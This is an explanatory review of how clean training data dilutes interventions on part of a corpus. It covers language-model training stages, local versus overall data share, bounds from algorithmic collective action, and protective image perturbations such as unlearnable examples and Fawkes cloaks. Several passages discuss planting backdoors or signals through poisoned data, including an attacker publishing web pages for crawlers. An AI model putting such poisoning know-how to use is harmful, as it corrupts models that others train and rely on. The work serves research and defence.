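# How clean data dilutes safety interventions applied to part of a training corpus

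## What dilution is and how to measure it

Training adjusts a machine-learning model's internal parameters until its outputs fit a training corpus, which is a collection of text, images or other records. People can try to change what the model learns by adding examples to the corpus or altering some that are already there. These added or altered examples are the intervention data, and the rest of the corpus is the clean data. "Clean" means only that the intervention did not add or alter the data, so clean data from the web can contain abuse, mistakes and stories about machines that behave badly.

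Dilution is the change in an intervention's effect as the amount of clean data grows. The definition covers both weakening, which is the usual worry, and strengthening. It also covers clean data that the model is trained on after the intervention ends.

Interventions seldom reach a whole corpus, because the people who make them seldom control all of it. An illustrator can add a protective perturbation, a small change meant to stop a model from learning from an image, to her own pictures, but not to other people's or to copies of her own that already circulate. An attacker who wants to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain feature, can publish some web pages and hope that a crawler collects them. A developer does control the corpus, but it is usually too large to change throughout. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports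 training two models on 32 trillion and 33 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Even one per cent of such a corpus is about 320 billion tokens, so a developer who wants to train a model on documents about good conduct will write some, or have another model write them, and add them to text that nobody rewrites.

### The stages of training

Developers train a language model in several stages and can apply an intervention at any of them. Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage, in which the model learns to predict each next token in general text. Midtraining continues on a smaller, selected set of documents, often with a lot of code and mathematics. Post-training then turns the model into an assistant. It usually combines fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset (here, mostly example conversations), with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces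 answers and the algorithm reinforces those that score well.

Developers have used the word "midtraining" loosely. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and posttraining whose data is more specialised than pretraining data but still includes some of the general pretraining text. The phase is typically shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

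The sizes of the training stages are easiest to see in Olmo 3, a family of open models whose makers publish the data from every stage. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and 100 billion for midtraining, followed by 50 or 100 billion, depending on the model, to adapt it to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the same family at 45 billion tokens. Other developers use many more tokens for midtraining. According to *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), recent coding models such as GLM-5 use hundreds of billions, and the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.26 trillion for each of two models.

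These proportions matter to anyone with a fixed supply of intervention data. Suppose a team has one billion tokens of it. Those tokens would make up about 0.017% of Olmo 3's pretraining text, 1% of its midtraining text, and about 2.2% of its post-training text. The share differs by a factor of more than a hundred depending on the stage in which the team uses the data.

### Count, overall share and local share

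Three quantities describe how much intervention data a model gets. The count is the number of intervention examples. The overall share is the percentage of all training data that is intervention data. The local share is the same percentage, measured only over training data that resembles a given input. For example, a developer might add documents about how an AI system should respond to a request for its own passwords. The overall share of these documents may be tiny, but their local share for prompts about passwords and AI systems may be large because few other documents discuss the subject.

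Both shares depend on how often the training algorithm draws from each source, which developers set with sampling weights, so they can't be calculated from file sizes alone. For LLM-jp-4, the old pretraining mixture and the new midtraining corpus each had a weight of one half, although they may have differed in size. A mix may also repeat documents, as Ettinger and colleagues note of their own. A thousand documents seen ten times each have the same share as ten thousand seen once, but they contain only a thousand different texts. An experiment on dilution should therefore report both the number of distinct examples and how many times the model saw them.

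Experimenters also have to choose what to hold fixed. The simplest design keeps the size of the corpus constant and swaps clean examples for intervention examples. The number of intervention examples and their share of the corpus then rise together, so either could cause a stronger effect. A better test of dilution keeps the number constant and adds clean data, so that only the share falls. If the effect stays level as the share falls, it probably depends on the number of examples rather than the share, at least over the range tested. Experimenters can also enlarge the whole corpus while keeping the share constant, so that only the number rises. Both of these designs make the corpus bigger, which means more training steps unless the experimenter cuts the number of passes through the data, and a model trained for longer may learn the intervention better for that reason alone.

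The effect of clean data depends on its topic as well as its amount. For example, a corpus of a million documents might contain 10,000 intervention documents on one topic and 9,900 clean documents on the same topic. The intervention documents then make up 1% of the corpus (the overall share) and about 50% of the documents on that topic (the local share). Adding another million clean documents halves the overall share to 0.5%. If none of the new documents are on the topic, the local share stays the same, but if all of them are, it drops to about 1%. An experimenter who reports only that the clean data doubled leaves out how much of the added data was on the topic, and the result may depend on that.

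Finally, a developer can mix clean data in with the intervention or train on it afterwards. When the data is mixed, the model sees both kinds of example throughout the run, and each round of updates reflects both. When the clean data comes afterwards, the model first learns the intervention and then goes through a stretch of training in which nothing reinforces it. A loss of effect during that stretch is called washout. An intervention that makes up 1% of a run can be spread evenly through it or fill its first hundredth. The share is the same, but the even spread tests mixing, while the early block mostly tests washout. A developer can also choose something in between by keeping a portion of old data in each later stage, as LLM-jp-4's developers did.

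### What an ideal predictor would learn from a mixture

A short calculation shows why local share can differ so much from overall share. Let a be the overall share, written as a fraction. Let p_I(x) be the frequency of input x within the intervention data and p_C(x) its frequency within the clean data. Draw one training example at random. The chance that it is an intervention example with input x is a·p_I(x), and the chance that it is a clean example with input x is (1−a)·p_C(x). Among all examples with input x, the fraction that comes from the intervention is therefore

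local share at x = a·p_I(x) / (a·p_I(x) + (1−a)·p_C(x)).

This is Bayes' rule applied to whether an example came from the intervention data or the clean data. It is easier to handle as odds. The odds at x equal the overall odds, a/(1−a), multiplied by the ratio p_I(x)/p_C(x), which measures how much more concentrated the intervention data is on x than the clean data is.

If a = 1%, the overall odds are 1 to 99. If the whole corpus is about one topic, the ratio for that topic is 1 and the local share is 1%. If the topic fills all of the intervention data and 1% of the clean data, the ratio is 100, the odds become 100 to 99, and the local share is about 50%. If x never occurs in the clean data, the local share is 100%, even if a is one millionth.

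An ideal predictor fits the mixture exactly, giving each answer the probability it has among the training examples with that input. It therefore weights the intervention's answers by the local share and the clean data's answers by the remainder. Suppose the intervention documents always answer a question with "no" and the clean documents always answer "yes". A model that samples its answers from these probabilities would reply "no" about 1% of the time at a local share of 1%, and half the time at 50%. A model that always gives its most probable answer would switch from always replying "yes" to always replying "no" as the local share passes 50%. The same dilution therefore looks gradual when the experimenter samples answers and abrupt when the experimenter takes the most probable one.

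This formula is hard to apply to real models because most prompts they receive don't appear word for word in the training corpus. For an input x that occurs in neither pile, the formula gives zero divided by zero. In practice, x has to stand for a class of similar inputs, such as a topic, a format or a style of question, and the researcher decides how broad to make it. Which inputs count as similar depends on how the model generalises, and researchers can't determine that by inspecting the corpus. Local share is therefore only an estimate for real models, although it is well defined in toy problems.

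### A guarantee for groups that plant a signal

The same mixture appears in the theory of algorithmic collective action, which studies how a group that controls part of a platform's data can steer the model trained on it. In *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023), a fraction a of a platform's users form a collective. Each member inserts a signal into their own record, such as an unusual character in a CV, and changes the record's label to a target the group has agreed on. The platform then trains a classifier, a model that assigns a label to each record, on these altered records and everyone else's unaltered ones. Success, S, is the probability that the classifier assigns the target label to a new record from the ordinary population once the signal has been inserted.

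Their first theorem gives a lower bound on that probability:

S ≥ 1 − ((1−a)/a) · (((1−ε)·Δ + ε)/(1−2ε)) · ξ.

Here ξ (xi) is an upper bound on how often the signal already occurs in the unmodified data. Δ (delta) measures how strongly that data favours another label over the target. It is the largest gap, across all inputs that carry the signal, between the probability of the most likely label and that of the target label. It ranges from 0, where the target is already the most likely label for every such input, to 1, where some such input always has a different label. ε (epsilon) accounts for imperfect learning. It bounds the total variation distance between the label probabilities on which the classifier acts and those in the mixture. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. An ideal classifier has ε = 0, and the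 middle factor then reduces to Δ.

Suppose the collective holds 0.1% of the data, Δ = 1 and learning is ideal. If the signal occurs in 0.01% of the unmodified data, the bound is 1 − 999 × 0.0001, or about 0.90. If it occurs in 1%, the subtracted term is nearly 10 and the bound guarantees nothing. The theorem also gives a collective size that is enough to guarantee a chosen level of success. For 90% success, a collective with about 0.1% of the data is enough if the signal is the rare one, and about 9% is enough if it is the common one. Imperfect learning lowers the guarantee. With the rare signal and ε = 0.4, the guarantee for the 0.1% collective drops from 0.90 to 0.50.

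The proof uses a condition on the local share at each input. With ideal learning, the classifier gives the target label at x whenever a·p_I(x) exceeds (1−a)·p_C(x)·Δ_x, where Δ_x is the gap at that input. Equivalently, the local share must exceed Δ_x/(1+Δ_x). This threshold is 50% where the clean data always gives one other label, and a third where its most common label leads the target label by 0.5 in probability. In the example above, a signal with a single fixed form has a local share of about 91% when it is rare and 9% when it is common, so an ideal classifier would give the target label only when the signal is rare. The guarantee of 0.90 is more cautious because it must also hold for signals that take many forms, some more common in the clean data than others.

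Labels are often harder to change than the data they describe. An artist, for example, can alter a picture but doesn't control the caption that a scraper attaches to it. For such collectives, Hardt and colleagues consider a strategy in which members insert the signal only if their record already has the target label. The guarantee then depends on p, the lowest probability that the target label has at any input in the base data. Under ideal learning, it is 1 − ((1−p)/(p·a))·ξ. With the rare signal, the same 0.1% collective and p = 10%, the guarantee falls from 0.90 to 0.10.

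Experiments testing the theory used almost 30,000 CVs from a freelancing platform to train a small language model, in more than two thousand runs, to tag each CV with IT skills. The signal was a rare small dash inserted every twenty words. When members of the collective could change both text and label, fewer than a hundred modified CVs, a fraction of one per cent, were enough for almost complete success. When they could change only the text, they needed a few hundred. Scrambling some of the other labels, which weakens the competing evidence, lowered the threshold, as expected from the role of Δ in the bound. Models with more training were easier to steer. This is good evidence that the rarity of a signal matters, but it comes from one dataset and a task with ten labels, which is very different from generating free text.

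### From infinite data to finite samples

The theorem treats the frequencies in the corpus as exactly known, as if the data were infinite. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms*, derive a version for n collective members among N users. For each form that the signal can take, the members' data must outweigh the competing evidence from everyone else by a margin for imperfect learning and another for sampling error. The second margin shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of records. Some forms need a larger collective than others, so the guaranteed success rises in steps as the collective grows. In a simulated dataset of one million car ratings, where the aim was to attach a chosen rating to a certain kind of SUV, the bound required a collective of about 10% of users, but just under 5% was enough in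 the trained model.

In this version, the guarantee depends on the collective's absolute size as well as its share. For a fixed percentage, a larger platform gives the collective more records, which improve its estimates and strengthen the guarantee. Members can plant a signal without any estimates by submitting the agreed pairs of signal and label, so the extra records only help them predict their success more precisely. Estimates change what a collective does when it wants to remove an association, because it must first work out which rival label is strongest.

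*Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) extended the infinite-data bound to several groups acting at once and added a penalty for groups that push different labels onto overlapping signals. Its finite-sample successor, *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026), describes success at each input as a competition between the group's own data and data from every other source. Groups combine their shares of the data when they plant the same label on the same signal, but groups of equal size whose signals do not overlap each have only their own share. On this account, a thousand artists who each used a different perturbation would gain little from their numbers.

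Battiloro and colleagues also note that removing an association is harder than adding one. A group that plants a signal can choose a feature that rarely occurs elsewhere, so the clean data barely counteracts it, but a group that wants a model to drop an association has to outweigh all the ordinary data that supports it. Many safety interventions are the harder kind because they concern behaviour on common requests. The 2026 bounds held up well on classifiers the team trained. Success met or exceeded the bound in all 60 configurations with boosted decision trees and in 58 with logistic regression. The two failures came where a linear model could not represent the pattern in the data. In 17 of the 60 configurations, however, the bound was too weak to exclude anything, so those cases are a weak test of it.

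### What the formulas leave out

Both calculations assume a learner that can represent any pattern in the mixture. Real models have limited capacity, and a small one may use it on the patterns that recur most often. Gauthier and colleagues cite Manoj and Blum's result that backdoor attacks on two-label classifiers can succeed if the model has spare capacity to memorise unusual points, and that linear models with more parameters are more vulnerable. The parameter ε can account for such shortfalls after they are observed, but it can't be used to predict them for a new model.

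The mixture formula does not take into account the number of documents. If only one document in a corpus of 32 trillion tokens mentions a subject, its local share is 100%, and an ideal predictor would adopt its content in full. A real training run might process that document only once, and the model might learn almost nothing from it. The finite-sample bounds account for sampling error in the frequencies, but not for how many times a network must be trained on a pattern to learn it.

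Regularisation is a third omission. These techniques keep a model from fitting its data too closely, so they tend to suppress an intervention that relies on a few unusual examples. In *Crowding Out the Noise*, Solanki, Bhange and colleagues (2026) studied differentially private training, which caps the size of the update that any one example can cause and then adds random noise, to prevent anyone from inferring from the model whether a given person's record was in the data. Across several datasets, the same collective had less influence on a model trained this way than on one trained normally. Two developers with identical corpora can therefore see different amounts of dilution if they train differently.

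The last gap is that the formula ignores the order of training. It assumes that training samples at random from one corpus, but a model that goes through pretraining, midtraining and post-training is trained on several corpora in turn. Pooling the stages to compute a single share would make 45 billion tokens of post-training look negligible beside 5.9 trillion of pretraining, although post-training is what makes the model an assistant. The formula can't predict the effect of clean data that comes after an intervention, and only an experiment that continues the training can measure the washout.

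## Images perturbed so that models cannot learn from them

Dilution is convenient to measure in image classifiers because researchers can choose exactly which training images carry an intervention and can score the result with one number, the accuracy on unaltered test images. The intervention here is a protective perturbation that the owner of some photographs adds before publishing them. Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021) gave such images their name in *Unlearnable Examples* and proposed a method that later papers still use as a baseline. They assume that the owner can alter only their own pictures, only once, and can neither see the rest of the training set nor influence the training.

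### Making error-minimising noise

Training lowers a classifier's loss, which measures how far its answers are from the correct labels. An image whose loss is already near zero barely changes the model's parameters. Error-minimising noise is a pattern of small pixel changes that brings an image's loss close to zero, so a network trained on the image learns little about what it shows. The pixel changes in adversarial examples instead raise the loss until a trained model makes a mistake.

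The noise has to work on a network that somebody else will train later. Huang and colleagues therefore build it alongside a source network of their own, by solving

min over θ of the average over all (x, y) of [ min over δ of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ], where no pixel change in δ exceeds ε.

Here x is an image, y its label, δ (delta) the noise, f_θ the source network with parameters θ (theta), and L the loss. The usual limit ε is 8/255, or 8 steps on the 0-to-255 scale of pixel brightness, a change people normally can't see. Both minimisations lower the same loss, the outer one by changing the network and the inner one by changing the pixels.

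The algorithm alternates between training the source network and adjusting the noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, each round starts by training the source network for ten steps on the images with their current noise. The algorithm then holds the network fixed and calculates which direction to change each pixel in every image to lower the loss. It moves the pixels by a tenth of ε, limits the total change to ε, and repeats this 20 times. The rounds continue until the source network misclassifies fewer than 1% of the noisy images. The network trains for only a few steps per round, presumably because a well-trained one would reach a low loss from the real content of the pictures, and changing the noise could then do little to lower it further.

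This procedure gives every image its own noise. In a faster version, all images of a class share one pattern, which the algorithm builds up over many images of that class. Making the shared patterns for CIFAR-10 took about 10% as long as an ordinary training run, compared with 60% for per-image noise. An owner can also add a finished pattern to new images, but a pattern repeated on every bird image is easier to discover.

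The two versions may work differently. A shared pattern predicts the label perfectly during training, so the network comes to rely on it and then fails on test images, which don't have it. Even random noise has this effect if all images of a class share it, but a trainer can get round random noise by stopping early, at about the fifteenth pass through the data. Separate noise for each image gives the network no obvious pattern to rely on. In this case random noise and noise that raises the loss had no effect, and only error-minimising noise worked. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the low loss itself causes the effect.

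*Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) describes a test in which error-minimising noise and three other kinds, made for one set of labels, failed to protect the same images when the trainer used different labels. One would expect this if the noise works as a code for the label. It is also a practical weakness, because the owner of a photograph doesn't know whether a stranger will label it "cat" or "animal".

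### Protecting every image, or most of them

When every CIFAR-10 training image carried its own noise, the test accuracy of ResNet-18, a common image network, fell from 94.77% to 19.93%. When all images in a class shared the same noise, accuracy fell to 16.42%. Random guessing would give 10%. Huang and colleagues generated the noise with a ResNet-18, but it also worked on other networks. VGG-11, an older design, was the least affected, yet it reached only 29.00% with per-image noise.

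The effect almost disappears when some images stay clean. Accuracy was 86.85% with noise on a random 80% of the images and 93.10% with noise on 40%. The noise may still protect the images it covers, because the 80% case leaves 10,000 clean images, and a network can learn a good deal from those without learning anything from the other 40,000.

The right comparison is therefore with a model trained on the clean part alone, which reached 84.30%. Adding 40,000 protected images raised accuracy by 2.55 points. Adding the same images without noise would have raised it by 10.65 points, to the 94.95% that the network reached in this set of runs with no protection. The protected images thus gave the trainer about 24% of the gain that unprotected ones would have given. The noise still worked when clean images were present, since a network trained only on the protected 80% did badly, as before. The network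 trained on both did not need to learn from the protected images because it could learn from the clean ones.

This measure becomes less informative as coverage falls. With 20% of the images protected, training on the clean images alone gives 93.75% accuracy, so even perfect protection would lower accuracy by only 1.2 points. Ordinary variation between training runs could hide that difference.

### Ruining a model and withholding one's own images

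An owner might add the noise for either of two purposes, and clean data affects them very differently. One is to ruin the model, so that scraping the images isn't worth the trouble. Whether this works depends on how many clean images the trainer can find, and the protected share hardly matters until it gets close to 100%. If a tenth of the images are left clean, that is only 5,000 pictures in CIFAR-10 but could be many millions in a large web collection. *Unlearnable Clusters* assumes that every image is protected, because a social media company could perturb everything its users upload. That would help only against a trainer who takes pictures from that company alone.

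The more modest aim is to keep a model from gaining anything from one's own images. Fawkes, a tool for cloaking portraits, has a similar purpose. The comparison with training on the clean part alone shows that this can largely succeed even when the finished model is excellent. Whether it helps the owner depends on what other data the trainer has. If someone perturbs a hundred photographs of cats, the model may gain nothing from them, but it will still learn to recognise cats from other images.

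Protection can still work when the owner controls every example of a class. Huang and colleagues added noise to all the training images of birds and left the other nine classes clean. Protected images made up only 10% of the training set, far below the 80% that had failed to ruin the model, but they made up 100% of the bird images. With noise per class, the network put almost all the test birds into other classes. It still recognised the other nine classes about as well as before, and it rarely mistook their images for birds.

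A network can still learn something about protected images when it also trains on related clean data. In another test, Huang and colleagues added protective noise to the ship images in CIFAR-10, then added those images as an extra class to CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The finished network couldn't recognise ships, but early in training it had recognised 60% of them. The researchers suspect this was because ships share features with some of the clean classes. A trainer who kept an early version of the network would have bypassed part of the protection.

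Huang and colleagues perturbed all the training photographs of 50 people in a face dataset of 10,575 people, then trained a network to identify the person in a photograph. The network correctly identified those 50 people in 16% of their clean test photographs, compared with 86% for everyone else. The 50 people made up less than half a per cent of those in the dataset, but the protection worked because the dataset contained no clean photographs of them.

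The same protection did much less against face verification, where the system only decides whether two photographs show the same person. This relies on general facial features, which the system could learn from the 10,525 unprotected people. It still matched photographs of the protected 50 well, though somewhat less well than those of the others. The local share therefore depends on the task, because clean photographs of anyone can help a system match faces, while only clean photographs of a particular person help it name that person.

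### Training that counteracts the noise

A trainer who suspects that images are protected can counter the noise with adversarial training. Before each update, the algorithm searches for the small pixel changes that raise the loss on an image the most, and then trains on the altered image. Error-minimising noise lowers the loss and this search raises it again, so the network can learn from the image. *Robust Unlearnable Examples* (Fu, He and colleagues, 2022) tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, letting the search change each pixel by up to 4/255. A network trained this way on clean images reached 89.51% accuracy, and one trained on a fully protected set, with noise at the usual limit of 8/255, reached 88.62%, so the protection lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

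Doubling the noise limit to 16/255, which makes the noise easier to see, restored much of the protection. When every image was protected, accuracy fell to 41.95%. When 80% were protected, training on the mixture gave 81.62% accuracy and training on the clean part alone gave 79.41%, so the trainer recovered about 22% of the possible gain. The figure under ordinary training was similar, at 24%, although the noise did far more damage there when every image was protected.

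Fu and colleagues also designed robust error-minimising noise to withstand the search. It adds a third level to the optimisation, so that the chosen pixel changes keep the loss low even after an opponent makes the most harmful change available. Producing this noise for CIFAR-10 took 22.6 hours, against 0.4 hours for the original kind. At the limit of 8/255, it held accuracy to 48.16% when it covered the whole training set, which looks like substantial protection.

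The partial-coverage figures for this noise are much worse. With 80% of the images protected, the mixture reached 88.09%, nearly nine points above the clean part alone, so the trainer recovered about 86% of the accuracy gain the protected images would have provided without the noise. The clean fifth of the data seems to have made the protected images usable. It may have taught the network what the classes look like, so that the network could find the same features under the noise. Whatever the cause, low accuracy at full coverage doesn't show that a noise will stop a model from learning from protected images in a mixture. At 16/255 the robust noise did stop this, with 79.00% for the mixture against 79.41% for the clean part.

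### Clean data from before the images arrived

Many developers fine-tune an image network pretrained on a large collection such as ImageNet instead of training one from scratch. The network has then already learned from clean data, so perturbing every image in the new dataset doesn't cover all of its training data. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet reached 61.82% accuracy after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 with error-minimising noise on every image, against 84.10% with clean images. Accuracy fell progressively as they replaced more of the pretrained layers with untrained ones, which is good evidence that pretraining let the network learn despite the noise.

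Their own method, BAIT, makes the noise compete with what a pretrained network already recognises. It uses one pattern per class and optimises the patterns at two levels. At one level, the source network trains on correctly labelled images that carry their own class's pattern. At the other, the algorithm might add the truck pattern to a picture of a cat and adjust that pattern until the network classifies the picture as a truck. The wrong targets start with classes that the network easily confuses and end with the least similar ones. With every image protected, the pretrained network reached only 14.40% accuracy.

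Clean data still diluted BAIT's effect, however. With 80% of the images protected, training on the mixture gave 74.95% accuracy and training on the clean part alone gave 73.88%. At 90% the figures were 71.88% and 67.57%, so the remaining tenth of clean images undid most of the damage. Li and colleagues also point to slight losses from adding protected images at 10%, 20% and 30% coverage, but the differences are between 0.03 and 0.53 points, too small to count as harm. BAIT was clearly better than the older noise at withholding the value of the protected images. At 80% coverage, the trainer recovered about 10% of the possible gain from BAIT's images and 65% from images with the older noise.

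*FUSE* (Cai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different weakness. Most earlier noise consists of fine detail, which a trainer can blur away with a low-pass filter that keeps only a picture's coarse structure. With one earlier method, such filtering raised accuracy from 13.54% to 54.16%. FUSE removes a random band of detail at each step while optimising the noise, so that what remains has to be enough to prevent learning, and adds terms that spread the noise across coarse and fine structure. At full coverage, it held the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained from scratch to 9.41% without the filter and 10.13% with it.

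At 80% coverage, the unfiltered mixture gave 84.66% accuracy, against 84.30% for the clean part. The clean-part accuracies that Cai and colleagues list at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% coverage match those of Huang and colleagues to the second decimal, so they probably come from the 2021 paper and not from new runs. If so, the 0.36-point gap could reflect the training set-up as easily as the noise. In the filtered comparison, where the figures are new, the mixture gave 79.38% and the clean part 77.30%. In both versions, the model is good at 90% coverage and useless at 100%. Cai and colleagues also repeated the single-class test, and accuracy on the protected birds dropped to nearly zero.

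The table compares these results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 80% coverage. "Gain recovered" is the improvement from adding the protected images, as a percentage of the improvement from adding the same images without noise.

| Noise and training | Clean part alone | Mixture | All images clean | Gain recovered | All images protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, ordinary training (Huang and colleagues) | 84.30% | 86.85% | 94.95% | 24% | 19.93% |
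| Error-minimising at 8/255, adversarial training (Fu and colleagues) | 79.41% | 89.10% | 89.51% | 96% | 88.62% |
| Error-minimising at 16/255, adversarial training | 79.41% | 81.62% | 89.51% | 22% | 41.95% |
| Robust at 8/255, adversarial training | 79.41% | 88.09% | 89.51% | 86% | 48.16% |
| Error-minimising, pretrained network (Li and colleagues) | 73.88% | 80.52% | 84.10% | 65% | 61.82% |
| BAIT, pretrained network | 73.88% | 74.95% | 84.10% | 10% | 14.40% |
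| FUSE, ordinary training (Cai and colleagues) | 84.30% | 84.66% | 94.66% | 3% | 9.41% |

Protective perturbations may be even less effective against larger pretrained models. Cai and colleagues tested FUSE on CLIP, a model pretrained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. CLIP classified 79.21% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly without fine-tuning, 90.52% after fine-tuning on clean images, and 86.24% after fine-tuning on images that were all protected with FUSE. The protected images therefore gave about 62% of the improvement that clean ones did. Images protected with the older error-minimising noise gave 97%. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned only the last part of CLIP's image network, so fine-tuning all of it could give a different result.

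### A method that reports harm at half coverage

In nearly all of these comparisons, adding protected images to clean ones helped the model a little or made no clear difference. *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports a large drop in accuracy instead. A model trained on CIFAR-10 with half of the images perturbed by the paper's method reached 69.68% accuracy, against 91.16% for a model trained on the clean half alone. With error-minimising noise, an older method, accuracy was 92.51%. The paper presents that small rise as a failure of the older method, which it is if the images' owner wants to ruin the model. If the owner only wants to withhold the images, the older method mostly succeeds, because clean images would have raised accuracy to 95.12%.

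The method aims to raise the Bayes error, the lowest error rate that any classifier could achieve on a given distribution. If 80% of the pictures with a certain appearance show cats and 20% show dogs, even the best classifier will be wrong about a fifth of them. The Bayes error is 1 minus the average over x of the largest p(c | x), where p(c | x) is the probability that image x belongs to class c. Zhang and colleagues estimate these probabilities from the labels of an image's neighbours, giving closer ones more weight, and measure closeness in the features of a ResNet-18. They then change the pixels by at most 8/255 to raise the estimated Bayes error. On CIFAR-10, the estimate rose from 0.0565 to 0.2453.

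In feature space, this moves images towards other classes while they keep their original labels. That could explain why the added data hurts. A picture of a cat that has the features of a dog but is still labelled "cat" misleads the model about real dogs, much as a labelling mistake would. Error-minimising noise doesn't cause this conflict, because it links the label to a pattern that clean images don't contain.

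It is less clear that the conflict is big enough to explain a loss of 21 points. In an extreme case, half the data would be perturbed, and every perturbed image would look exactly like a clean image of another class, spread evenly over the other nine. Half the images that look like dogs would then be clean dogs, and the rest would carry nine different labels, with under 6% each. An ideal predictor that chose the most probable label would still predict "dog" every time, so something else must contribute to the loss. The perturbations might move images mainly between a few similar classes, so that one wrong label is the most common among some groups of similar images, or the network might fit individual misleading examples instead of averaging over them. If the second explanation is right, stopping training early or using a standard defence against wrong labels should recover much of the accuracy.

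The paper's proof puts no limit on a model's accuracy on the test images. It shows that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error of the training data does not go down, even if some images have to stay clean. But the test images come from the original distribution, whose Bayes error the method leaves unchanged. There is also evidence that a trainer can counter the perturbations, since adversarial training on the perturbed images gave 74.5% accuracy, compared with 28.12% for ordinary training at full coverage.

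Neither of the 2026 papers, by Li and colleagues and by Cai and colleagues, includes the Bayes-error method among its baselines, so their partial-coverage tables can't confirm or contradict the 69.68%. A replication would need the same half-and-half mixture, a model trained on the clean half under identical settings, and several random seeds. It should also include a defence against wrong labels, because a trainer whose accuracy dropped by 21 points after adding new data would probably try one or leave the new data out.

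## Cloaks for one person's photographs or one artist's work

Protection for a face, an artist's style or a single concept depends on what percentage of the images of that person, by that artist or of that concept are altered, not on the percentage altered across the whole training set. Huang and colleagues protected 50 people who had no clean photographs in the training set. In practice, most people have some clean photographs online, such as on a friend's page or an employer's website.

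Unlike error-minimising noise, the alterations known as cloaks teach a model something false about the person or the style.

### How a cloak moves a face

A face-recognition network converts each photograph into a list of numbers, its features. Photographs of the same person have similar features, so they lie close together in what researchers call feature space. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, designed small pixel changes that move a photograph a long way in this space. For a photograph x of a user, say Alice, their algorithm takes a photograph x_T of somebody else and solves

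min over δ of Dist(Φ(x_T), Φ(x + δ)), where the visible change |δ| stays below ρ.

The feature extractor Φ (phi) is the part of the network that computes the features, and Dist is the distance between two sets of features. The limit ρ (rho) keeps the cloak hard to see. The algorithm draws candidate people at random from a public dataset and picks one whose features are very unlike Alice's.

A tracker, meaning anyone who trains a recognition model without Alice's consent, then trains on the cloaked pictures under her name. The model learns that Alice's face lies near the other person's. A street camera's picture of her has no cloak, so it lands at her real position. The model has no examples of Alice there, so it gives the picture the name of whoever else is closest. This only works if the model includes enough other people. A model with two names misidentified the user 68% of the time, and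 models with more than six names did so over 99% of the time. When Shan and colleagues cloaked all of a user's photographs using the tracker's own feature extractor, the model misidentified every clean test photograph.

### What a few uncloaked photographs undo

The protection was much weaker when the tracker also had clean photographs. Once more than 15% of the user's photographs were uncloaked, the model misidentified fewer than 39% of the test pictures, so it still recognised the user most of the time.

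One likely explanation is geometric. Cloaked photographs lie far from Alice's real face, so they give the model almost no evidence about the region where uncloaked pictures of her will fall. The clean photographs lie in that region and are all labeled with her name. The cloaked share is 85% across all her photographs but close to zero near her real face. Shan and colleagues suggest publishing more cloaked photographs to overwhelm the clean ones. If the geometric explanation is right, this should help only to the extent that the model struggles to learn two separate regions for one name.

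Clean photographs can also reveal the cloaks. When a tracker has both clean and cloaked photographs of Alice, they form two clusters in feature space, and the gap between them was three standard deviations larger than the average for ordinary people. Alice can avoid this by choosing a target face at an average distance instead of a very distant one. In the tests, that choice did not weaken the protection when all the photographs were cloaked.

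A better remedy was to add decoy photographs that compete with the clean ones. The user opens an account under another name and fills it with pictures of a different or computer-generated face, altered so that their features match those of her uncloaked photographs. The model is then trained on two names for similar features. With one decoy for each cloaked photograph, protection stayed above 87% as long as fewer than 31% of the user's photographs were uncloaked, the point at which decoys outnumber clean photographs by about two to one. Doubling the number of decoys raised protection by another 5.5%, and the paper's introduction reports protection above 80% with half the photographs uncloaked. This fits the theory of collective action, in which a planted label has to outweigh competing labels at the inputs that matter.

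These figures are for a user who knows which feature extractor the tracker uses. When the decoys had to work against four possible extractors at once, average protection stayed above 65% up to the same 31%.

### One perturbation against every later model

The Fawkes experiments hold the tracker's model fixed and vary the photographs. In *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue that this leaves out the main problem for a user, who perturbs a picture only once, before publishing it. A tracker who has copied the picture keeps that version and can choose a training method years later.

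Radiya-Dixit and colleagues describe the contest as a game played in rounds. In each round the user publishes new perturbed pictures, and the tracker can train on everything collected so far. If the tracker eventually finds a model that the old cloaks don't fool, it can train that model on the old pictures alone and ignore newer ones, including those with better cloaks. It doesn't need the newer pictures because faces change slowly. They cite evidence that a model trained on pictures of someone at 20 can still recognise them at 30. They conclude that there can be no arms race, because the user can't change pictures that the tracker already has.

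A cloaked photograph becomes clean data as soon as someone builds a model that the cloak doesn't fool. The clean share of Alice's photographs can then go from zero to 100% without anyone publishing a new picture. Pictures from before she started using the tool also add to the clean data, as do those that other people post later.

The share of cloaked photographs may also matter less in large systems than the Fawkes tests suggest. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran their main tests with a nearest-neighbour rule, which they consider more typical of large systems. The rule gives a new photograph the name attached to the stored photograph with the most similar features, so one clean picture can be enough to identify a person, however many cloaked ones are stored with it.

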